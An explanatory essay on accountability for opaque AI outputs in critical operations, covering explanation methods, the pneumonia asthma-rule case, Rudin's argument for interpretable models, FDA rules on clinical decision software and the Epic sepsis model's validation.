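# Black-box AI outputs and accountability in critical operations

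## What a black-box output is and why institutions need reasons

A black-box output is a result from an AI system that people rely on without being able to follow how the system reached it. It may be a score, forecast, alert or recommendation, and it may well be correct, but it comes without a rationale, meaning the considerations that produced this particular output, in a form that a responsible person can assess. This gap matters most in critical operations, which are activities where a wrong or delayed decision can cause deaths, disrupt essential services or do serious financial harm. Hospitals, banks, airlines, weather services, armed forces and utilities all run such operations. In each of them, an operator (such as a clinician, controller or targeting officer) acts on the output, and an institution has to answer for the result.

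### Where the opacity comes from

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, examined systems such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scores and distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read the code even when it is open to inspection. The third is machine learning itself, at the scale of useful systems. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, describe how this third kind of opacity arises in a deep neural network, a large array of simple units joined by a very large number of links. Training adjusts the strengths of the links until performance improves. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so neither the developer nor the operator knows in advance how the network will treat an unfamiliar input.

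The remedy depends on why a system is opaque. A contract or court order can end secrecy, and an institution that lacks technical skill can hire people who read code. Neither helps much with complexity, because an expert with full access can list every number in the network and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that people make too much of this last problem. Whoever deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and outsiders can demand the grounds for that decision even when the mechanism is hard to follow. An institution with no such grounds has chosen to go without them, and Kroll calls deploying inadequate technology "malpractice". This seems right about systems as a whole but is less convincing about single outputs, because good grounds for trusting a model over a thousand cases do not show whether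 the next case is one of its errors.

### Accountability and the records it needs

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences include fines, dismissal, a veto on the decision and bad publicity. This definition is narrower and easier to test than the common use of "accountability" to mean something like good conduct or openness.

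Transparency is not enough under this definition, because a utility could publish every technical detail of its software without any particular body ever examining it. For Bovens, the actor is always a person or an organisation. Software is neither, so an institution that acts on a black-box output has to answer for it as part of its own conduct.

This kind of questioning depends on traceability, the ability to reconstruct a decision from records of data, model version, output and human action. Kroll (2021) argues in *Outlining Traceability* that the records should show how people built the system and for what purpose, as well as what the machine did. The law has begun to require at least the logs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging so that regulators can check whether a system operated as intended (*Audit Trails for Accountability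 in Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Three things one can explain

A request to "explain the AI" can concern the model in general, one output, or the process around both. Guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, titled *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation governs a system from design to use, from outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in a particular decision. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, also distinguishes how a model works internally from the main factors behind one output. An institution can explain its testing and approvals very well and still be unable to explain why the system produced a particular alert.

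There are two usual ways to make a model or its output understandable. One is to use an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, whose structure is simple enough for a person to see how it reaches its outputs. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost this way, if any. The other is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method produces afterwards. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives as examples LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. LIME varies the inputs slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model near that one case.

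An approximation may not be fully faithful, meaning that it may not accurately describe what produced the output. A simple formula cannot match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. For example, if two inputs usually rise and fall together, the explanation may credit one when the model relies on the other, and nobody will notice until the inputs stop moving together.

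Even a faithful explanation may not satisfy a forum. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) cites the legal scholar Hildebrandt for the view that data protection law calls for a justification of the decision rather than an account of the heuristics behind it. A list of influential sensor readings explains why a system recommended stopping a machine, but it does not show that stopping the machine was right.

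### One recommendation, four tasks

Institutions use reasons for four tasks: authorising a system, challenging an output while there is still time, reconstructing a failure, and assigning responsibility and repair. Bovens treats accountability as mainly retrospective, which best fits the last two tasks, but adds that it also works through prevention and anticipation. An invented example shows how much records and test results help with each task.

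A water utility uses a neural network that monitors vibration, motor current, flow and pressure at its pumping stations and can recommend a shutdown. At 02:40, the night-shift controller sees only a recommendation to stop one station within ten minutes. Ignoring a correct recommendation will wreck the pumps, and following a wrong one will drain the reservoir that feeds a hospital.

The utility's board had to authorise the network before any of this. It relied on validation, which means testing, before and during use, whether a model performs as intended for its stated purpose. The network ran for two years without anyone acting on its recommendations, while engineers recorded what happened to the pumps. Comparing a system's outputs with later events over many cases in this way is called outcome verification. The network caught 90 of the 100 genuine faults and raised 60 false alarms, while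 the old alarms caught 70 and raised 200 false ones. The board could reasonably approve the network on those figures without a rationale for any single output.

That evidence could still miss a flaw in the network. Suppose technicians routinely fitted an extra sensor to any pump they already suspected. The network might have learned to treat the extra sensor as the sign of a fault. It would then do well in the trial but badly once the technicians changed their routine. Kroll gives a similar example from lending, where a model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay. Even if the correlation were strong, the model could be unfit, because nice clothes do not make people creditworthy. An explanation of how the network works in general could expose the sensor shortcut, as could a test with the extra sensor's data removed, if somebody thought to run it. Thinking of such tests is a job for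 effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to have a model changed.

The controller's position at 02:40 is much worse than the board's. In the trial, 90 of the 150 recommendations were right, so this one has a three in five chance of being right. If a needless shutdown does less than one and a half times the harm of a missed fault, always obeying does less harm than always ignoring the recommendations, and the utility could defend that policy from the trial results alone. But always obeying doesn't require a controller, and to do better, the controller has to tell the 90 right recommendations from the 60 wrong ones, which the overall success rate doesn't help with.

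The controller might be able to check a rationale. Suppose the recommendation came with a note that outlet pressure had dropped to zero while everything else looked normal. The controller knows that a crew is replacing the outlet pressure gauge tonight, and can reject the recommendation in under a minute. The controller could find the same thing in the raw readings, but there are many of them and only ten minutes to go through them. An unfaithful rationale could do more harm than none, since it would send the controller to the wrong instrument. Operators with no practical way to check are likely to fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Liu and Xu (2025) note in *Human-controllable AI* that worries about over-reliance arise precisely when machine accuracy surpasses human experience, so a good validation record may make automation bias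 worse.

Suppose the controller complies, the only fault was in the gauge, and the hospital loses pressure at six in the morning. Investigators can reconstruct most of the failure from records. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) lists what an artificial agent should record: the state of the world at each decision point, the options considered and taken, with justifications, and the observed results. A neural network of this kind has no list of options or justifications to store. However, if the utility kept the readings and an exact copy of the network, investigators can run it again with a normal pressure value in place of the zero and see whether the recommendation goes away. This test comes close to identifying the cause of the recommendation, even if the network gave no rationale at the time.

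The "exact copy" condition is hard to meet. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to deliver software and AI systems. None records by default a fingerprint computed from the full configuration that determines an AI system's behaviour, including the model version, its instructions, its tools and its runtime settings. Of the 27 platforms built for serving models or agents, 16 record fixed version numbers by default, but systems reach those versions through labels that can later be moved to other versions. The survey covers default settings as vendors document them, so a utility could record more, but it would have to decide to do so before the accident.

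Responsibility and repair depend only partly on a rationale. The hospital can claim compensation without one, and the records show who approved the network, who scheduled the gauge replacement and who stopped the pumps. Judging the controller is harder. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as a combination of understanding, the ability to intervene and traceable responsibility. The controller could intervene but could not understand the recommendation, so it would be unfair to put much of the blame on the controller. More of it belongs with the managers who set up the job that way.

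If engineers know that a disconnected gauge caused the network's error, they can fix it by adding a rule to catch disconnected gauges. Otherwise, they can only retrain the network without knowing whether that will solve the problem. Rerunning the model may reveal the cause, but it matters who reruns it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* argues that such explanations fail in disputes where the explainer's interests conflict with the recipient's. For example, a supplier facing a damages claim has an incentive to choose the explanation method that favors its case.

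### Whether people do any better

A serious objection is that human decisions are opaque too. Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people have never met. Loan officers and parole boards rely on hunches they cannot explain, and the reasons they give afterwards may have little to do with what led to their decisions. In one experiment, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the picture they had rejected. Most did not notice, and sincerely explained why they had chosen the face they were handed.

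Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, and they accept that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis. But they object to demands to see a system's internals. They want the sort of reason that one person gives another to justify an action, and they think machines can supply it.

Accountability has never depended on people having perfect insight into themselves. An inquiry can question the controller, compare the answers with the logs and with colleagues' memories, and order retraining or take away a licence, even if the controller's stated reason was not the true cause. The utility can also retrain or withdraw the network, but it cannot question the network in this way or penalise it in any meaningful way. A controller who is told to "check for maintenance work before you believe a zero" can also apply that advice to every gauge the next night, while the network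 needs new data and another round of validation.

Giving a reason also tends to commit a person to acting on it. In follow-ups to the experiment with faces, people kept choosing the face they had defended, even though they had not originally chosen it. If a controller claims to check maintenance schedules and then fails to, colleagues will object. Post-hoc explanation methods such as LIME have no comparable effect on the model they describe, so the model will not come to match a wrong explanation.

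Hill replies differently in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, arguing that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, and that we have long experience of how people go wrong. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may fail in ways nobody has seen before. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it supports more testing at least as much as more explanation. A long record of outcomes under varied conditions would address much of the worry about unfamiliar errors.

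The objection does set a sensible standard for explanations. The controller needs roughly what a competent colleague would say over the phone, not the network's internal numbers. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, argues for keeping this human standard in public administration, where the agency stays fully responsible however it reached its decision and people can question it in ordinary language. The weak point is again faithfulness, because an official can write a sensible reason for a decision without knowing what drove the model's output. Anyone who appeals will then be arguing against a reason that played no part in that output.

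## Pneumonia risk models and the price of an understandable model

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones at home. Hospital treatment cost roughly 18 to 28 times as much as home treatment, and patients who did not need a hospital were safer outside it. One model, a neural network, predicted very well, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because nobody could tell what it had learned. Researchers have since compared opaque and interpretable models on the same patients, which shows how much accuracy a hospital gives up by using a model its doctors can understand.

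### Eight models with similar accuracy

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. Each record held 46 findings from around the time of admission, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers built eight models from 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

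One model used logistic regression, a standard statistical method in medicine that multiplies each finding by a weight and adds up the results. Another came from a rule learner, a program that searches the data for rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict survival". The neural network had about 600 weights.

The researchers chose a measure that fitted the decision. They counted the deaths among the patients each model rated most likely to survive. When each model selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. For any share of patients between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The neural network and logistic regression were both among the three best performers. The researchers calculated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and the other models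 would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million test cases.

A second dataset seems to show a much larger gap. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports on 2,287 patients at five institutions, some of whom had stayed at home. The models predicted "dire outcomes", which included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. They were scored by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best neural network scored 0.863 and logistic regression scored 0.774.

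Most of that gap probably has little to do with opacity. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.829 when the researchers trained it on 800 patients, but it did worse when they used all 1,601. They suspected that their method of choosing variables was the cause. The rule learner scored 0.851 on the same test, and its difference from the network was not statistically significant. A hospital that chose the rules over the network would have lost about 0.012 of AUC, or possibly none.

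The rule sets were only partly readable, though. In the 1997 study, each set held between 90 and 427 rules, and the program used a weighted vote when rules disagreed about a patient. A doctor could hardly predict the result of a vote among dozens of rules, even though each rule was easy to read.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers on the original project, including Caruana, kept the network away from patients. The rule learner had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that helps decide who goes home would rate asthmatics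 as low-risk and recommend withholding the care that had kept them alive.

The published work from the 1990s does not mention the rule. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe how the rule learner worked and list asthma among its inputs, but do not report what it found about asthma. The story of the decision therefore rests on an account from twenty years later. Caruana and colleagues found the pattern again when they trained a new model on the same patients, so the pattern itself is not in doubt.

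The problem came from using hospital records to decide who could be treated at home. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that any model built from these records relies on the assumption that patients who rarely die in hospital would do just as well at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997, but it was false for asthmatics. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have shown this, but the researchers thought it would be unethical because some very sick people would have ended up at home.

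Ordinary validation could not have caught the error either. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so the model's low-risk rating for asthmatics was accurate on the test data. Correcting the model would, if anything, have lowered its score. The water utility's network in the previous section had a similar problem with its extra sensor, but a change of routine would eventually have exposed that shortcut. The pneumonia model's error might have gone unnoticed until an asthmatic died at home.

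If the rule learner had learned the pattern, the neural network almost certainly had too. The researchers knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthmatics or removing asthma from the inputs. But they worried about what else it might have learned. For example, if doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Nobody could check for such patterns by looking at the weights, so the researchers chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix this by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive.

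I think this is the best kind of argument for an interpretable model, because it doesn't depend on anyone wanting an explanation for a particular patient. A doctor who knows how hospitals treat asthmatics can see that the rule is dangerous, but only if the rule is visible. This kind of review is effective challenge, and no amount of extra test data from the same hospitals could have replaced it.

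The cost of this caution is harder to work out. Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 that their best network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, while doctors had sent home 280. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. They put the possible saving across American emergency departments at about $1.5 billion a year. However, that figure compares the network with doctors' usual practice, and an interpretable model with nearly the same AUC would probably have achieved much of the saving. The estimate also assumes that the 132 patients whom doctors admitted but the network would have sent home would have done equally well at home, which is the same assumption that failed for asthmatics.

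### A model made of graphs

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 hospital patients with a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. It has this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death. The function g turns that probability into log odds, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that assigns points to one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ assigns points to a combination of two inputs, such as age and cancer. If every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the model is logistic regression in its simplest form.

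The training program first builds the single-input curves out of many small decision trees. It does this on 100 random resamplings of the data and averages the results, which reduces the influence of flukes and shows how uncertain each part of a curve is. The program then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of inputs by how much each would reduce the remaining errors. It adds the best pairs, and tests on held-back training data determine how many to keep. The pneumonia model has 46 single inputs and 10 pairs, and a person can view each of these 56 terms as a graph or a heat map.

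Each term averages zero over the training patients, so a doctor can delete one without shifting the average prediction. To get a patient's risk, the model adds up the points and converts the total into a probability. For example, a baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14% if nothing else about the patient is unusual. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises it to about 30% or more. Since the prediction comes entirely from this sum, the list of points shows exactly how the model calculated it.

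The asthma problem was easy to see in this form, because the asthma graph gave patients with the condition a negative score. Doctors could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma added to the risk. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason as asthma, which the team in the 1990s had not noticed. The heart rate graph looked odd too, which led the researchers to discover that the database recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero, so it contained no values between 40 and 120.

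Doctors cannot use hospital records to work out how much risk asthma should add for someone who stays at home, so a doctor who edits the asthma term has to supply a number that nobody can validate on the same data. Deleting the term may still leave some of the misleading pattern in the terms for overlapping inputs, such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs show correlations and can change when somebody retrains the model with different inputs.

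They compared the GA2M with other methods by AUC on the pneumonia patients and on a newer task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving:

| Model | Type | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | Interpretable | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Interpretable | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
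| Random forest | Opaque | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | Opaque | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table leaves out the neural network from the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues write that it had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put it at roughly 0.86, the same as the GA2M. Caruana confirms in the abstract of a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the new model was as accurate as the best of the old networks. So on this problem, choosing an understandable model now meant giving up little or no accuracy.

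Much of the improvement over logistic regression came from the GA2M's curves. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges for the logistic regression model. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M those ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The model is harder to understand in the readmission task, which had 3,956 inputs and produced a GA2M with more than 4,000 terms. The GA2M performed as well as boosted trees, but nobody is going to inspect 4,000 graphs carefully. The researchers suggest sorting the terms by importance, or showing a doctor only those that matter most for the patient at hand. This works well for understanding one prediction, but it is a weaker safeguard against another asthma rule, because a term that endangers a small group of patients may be far down a list sorted by overall importance.

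### Rudin's case against black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires opacity. Simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on properly prepared tabular data with meaningful columns.

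Rudin's own example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers improved performance much more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data and false assumptions. Their most accurate final models were simple. If this is typical, comparisons on a fixed dataset understate the value of interpretable models, because they leave out the improvements from understanding the first version.

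Another example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using only age, sex and number of past offences, was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The COMPAS questionnaire is also so long that if clerks enter 1% of the answers wrongly, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

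COMPAS also illustrates Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that approximated the COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the effect of race in their model may have been partly or wholly due to those factors. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well not have depended on race apart from these correlations.

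Rudin admits that interpretable models can be expensive to build. Finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard, and someone who knows the field has to define useful inputs. Rudin argues that this work costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. That is plausible for a court system or a large hospital network, but less so for a small hospital that has no analysts and can only buy what vendors offer.

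### Do people understand interpretable models?

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested this argument's assumption that people understand interpretable models better. They trained two interpretable and two opaque types of model on two tasks: identifying Portuguese students at risk of failing, and estimating house prices in King County, Washington. Participants then saw the details of a student or a house and tried to predict the model's output. In another exercise, they also saw the output and tried to name the input that had mattered most.

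The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the interpretable and the opaque models. The best results on both exercises came from people working with opaque models, sometimes with SHAP, the post-hoc method from the previous section. One reason was that people misread the interpretable models. Despite detailed instructions, people shown a diagram of a decision tree often picked the input at the top as the most important, even when it was not.

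This is good evidence that a readable structure doesn't guarantee understanding, and an institution should test its explanations on the people who will use them. It is weaker evidence against Rudin's argument, because guessing a model's output is a different skill from noticing that the model is dangerous. The doctors in Pittsburgh needed only to see one rule and know enough medicine to distrust it, without having to predict what the rule learner would do with a given patient.

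Bell and colleagues' accuracy results mostly support Rudin. The opaque and interpretable models performed similarly on general measures, and the opaque ones did better only on measures specific to the task, such as how many of the 25% of cases a model ranked highest were correct. That exception could matter a great deal in practice, because a school that can tutor only a quarter of its students cares mainly about whether the model picks the right ones.

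All of these comparisons date from 2022 or earlier. Newer models may now be more accurate than understandable ones on some tabular datasets, but there may be little accuracy left to gain on the pneumonia records. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues found that their neural network hardly improved beyond about 3,000 training cases, and that very different methods reached similar accuracy. This suggests that the 46 findings, rather than the choice of method, limited accuracy.

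### Images, text and weather

The case for interpretable models is much weaker when the inputs have no meaning on their own. A doctor can judge whether a curve for age makes sense, but not a curve for the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but maintains that designers can build some forms of it into the models without losing accuracy. Weather fields are similar to images because they consist of values at many points, and forecasters judge the AI models that process them mainly by their accuracy.

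Text is somewhere in between. The New York grid data included free-text repair tickets, and the readmission data included summaries of doctors' notes. In both projects, researchers turned the text into meaningful columns and then used an interpretable model. This works if they know in advance what to look for, but the model can't use any information the columns leave out.

Shortcuts like the asthma rule also occur in images. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that used the word "portable", which some machines print on the image. The word describes the equipment rather than the patient's lungs. Highlighting the parts of an image that a network relies on may expose such a shortcut. However, Rudin shows that the highlights can look almost the same for evidence of a husky as for evidence of a flute, so they reveal little about how the network uses the highlighted parts.

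In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that people can sometimes establish that an opaque method is reliable without understanding it. They consider the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produces images of black holes. Its measurements are so sparse that many images would fit them, and analysis takes years, so astronomers would like to speed it up with machine learning. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers should trust machine learning only where other methods can independently check the results. Where such checks exist, they see little need for interpretable models. They build on the philosophers Durán and Jongsma, who hold that people are justified in believing the outputs of a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

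The condition about independent checks matters most, and the pneumonia network would have failed it. Every test used patients whom hospitals had already treated, and no other method could show what would have happened to the asthmatics at home. Doboszewski and Elder also find that the most serious problem in their own field comes from the simulations used for training rather than from the machine learning. Astronomers do not fully understand these simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and a network that learns from them may reproduce their errors. In both cases, knowing where the training data came from matters more than knowing what the network does with them.

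### Who benefits from opacity

A model may also be opaque because its owner prefers it that way. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it, but a company cannot easily charge for three short rules. Rudin also points out that companies that sell such models are not necessarily harmed by wrong predictions. For example, a data-entry mistake may keep someone in prison for extra years without any loss to the vendor.

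Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, develop this into a legal argument. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to act for others serves their own interests instead, and the others cannot see enough to prevent it. Cofone and Strandburg regard organisations that make decisions with algorithms as, to varying degrees, agents of the public. These organisations usually defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a published system or that competitors would copy it. Both dangers can be real, but these arguments can also hide bias or careless design, so Cofone and Strandburg think courts and regulators should not accept them without scrutiny.

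They propose starting with information that an organisation can release safely, such as how often the system errs and whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups. Suspicious patterns would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut. Disclosure could also vary by audience, so a regulator might see details that competitors would not.

Rudin goes further and suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could ban an opaque model wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A milder rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems easier to defend because a regulator wouldn't have to decide when two models are equally good. The organisation would also have to try an interpretable method at least once, although it would have little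 reason to try very hard if it wants to sell the opaque model.

Accuracy figures and error rates would not have revealed the asthma problem, because the network's predictions were correct for asthmatics in hospital. Cofone and Strandburg's proposal could still have helped, because they also want organisations to disclose the characteristics of their training data. A doctor who learned that every patient in the 1997 study had been in hospital would have had good reason to ask what happens to patients who are sent home.

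## Hospital alerts and the rule that clinicians can check the basis

Under American law, software does not count as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one, if clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation and the software meets three other conditions. An explanation can therefore replace FDA review, on the assumption that clinicians who see the basis of bad advice will recognise that it is bad. The Pittsburgh researchers recognised that the pneumonia model's asthma rule was bad, but they had time to study it, which a nurse who gets an alert about a deteriorating patient usually lacks.

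### Four conditions for avoiding regulation

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. Software escapes regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
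3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The first criterion keeps AI that analyses scans and heart traces under regulation, whatever explanation comes with it. Software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is also a device, because the stream counts as a pattern, whereas a single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information.

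Under the third criterion, software may inform a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. In 2022 the FDA took this to mean that software had to offer a list of options, which was awkward when only one treatment made sense. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. The law firm Covington points out that the guidance does not explain how a developer should establish that only one is appropriate.

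The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a version that made a minor correction on two pages. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not seek public comment, and that its commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI. The guidance mentions AI only once, in a list of methods that a developer might have used. It is not binding, and developers can meet the criteria in other ways.

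### What developers have to disclose

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, why they matter and how to obtain them;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
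- relevant facts about the particular patient with each recommendation, including any missing or unexpected data.

The FDA expects this information even when the software is complex or proprietary. It also warns developers against overloading clinicians with detail.

Most of the list would help a clinician judge the software in general, and only the last item concerns the patient at hand. Two of the FDA's examples show how that item can affect whether a program qualifies for the exemption. One program suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease by matching a patient's records to practice guidelines. It shows the doctor which of the guidelines' criteria the patient meets, so it can qualify. Another program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's records and the radiologist's findings. Its developer discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites,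 and doctors have enough time to consider the advice. The FDA still classes the program as a device, partly because doctors cannot find out which variables most influenced a recommendation.

The criterion suits the kidney program because a doctor can look up the guidelines and check the match. It is harder to apply to a model that learned its own rule from data. The developer of the mammogram program could respond by adding a list of influential variables from a post-hoc method such as SHAP. But none of the FDA's four recommendations includes providing evidence that such a list is faithful to the model.

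### Why urgent alerts fail the test

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions able to meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It links this to automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because no alert prompted them. The FDA says this bias increases in urgent situations.

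For example, the FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from their weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device. Software that searches patient records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff is also a device. It fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnosis or instruction, and the fourth because the decision is urgent.

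Law firms have criticised this position. Covington notes that the FDA used to attach the time limit to the third criterion and moved it to the fourth after critics said it had no basis in the statute. It also notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and adds that the FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper.

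The citation offers weak support, but the FDA's conclusion is reasonable. A doctor with ten minutes to act can't assess the training data behind an alert, however clearly the developer describes it. If the software fails the criterion, the FDA oversees it rather than banning it or leaving each clinician to judge it.

### How one sepsis score reached hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can kill within days. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research associating each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Early sepsis is hard to distinguish from other illnesses, so hospitals have good reason to want a warning system.

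More than half of American hospitals use electronic health records from Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model with data from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

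The score spread quickly because it was part of software that hospitals already had. Epic also offered financial incentives. STAT found that the company had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. By 2021, 170 Epic customers were using the sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals.

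The first version was a form of logistic regression, so its structure would have been fairly easy to understand. The researchers who later tested it complained instead of secrecy, because the vendor's performance documents were confidential. Epic disputed the complaint, and in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, a spokesperson says that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs. Even on Epic's account, that access was for administrators, who did not receive the alerts.

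### What researchers found at Michigan Medicine

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, had a licence to use the score. In 2021, researchers there published what they called its first independent validation. They examined about 38,500 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, including 2,552 that involved sepsis. They left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, so that they could test whether the score gave useful warning.

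The score had an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's chosen threshold, it flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Reassessing patients at every high score to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours would have taken 109 assessments per case.

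The score added little, judging by the figures on antibiotics. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. It missed 1,709 others with sepsis, and about 40% of them, roughly 680 patients, also did not receive timely antibiotics. So it flagged only about one in five of the patients who most needed an alert, those whom clinicians were slow to treat.

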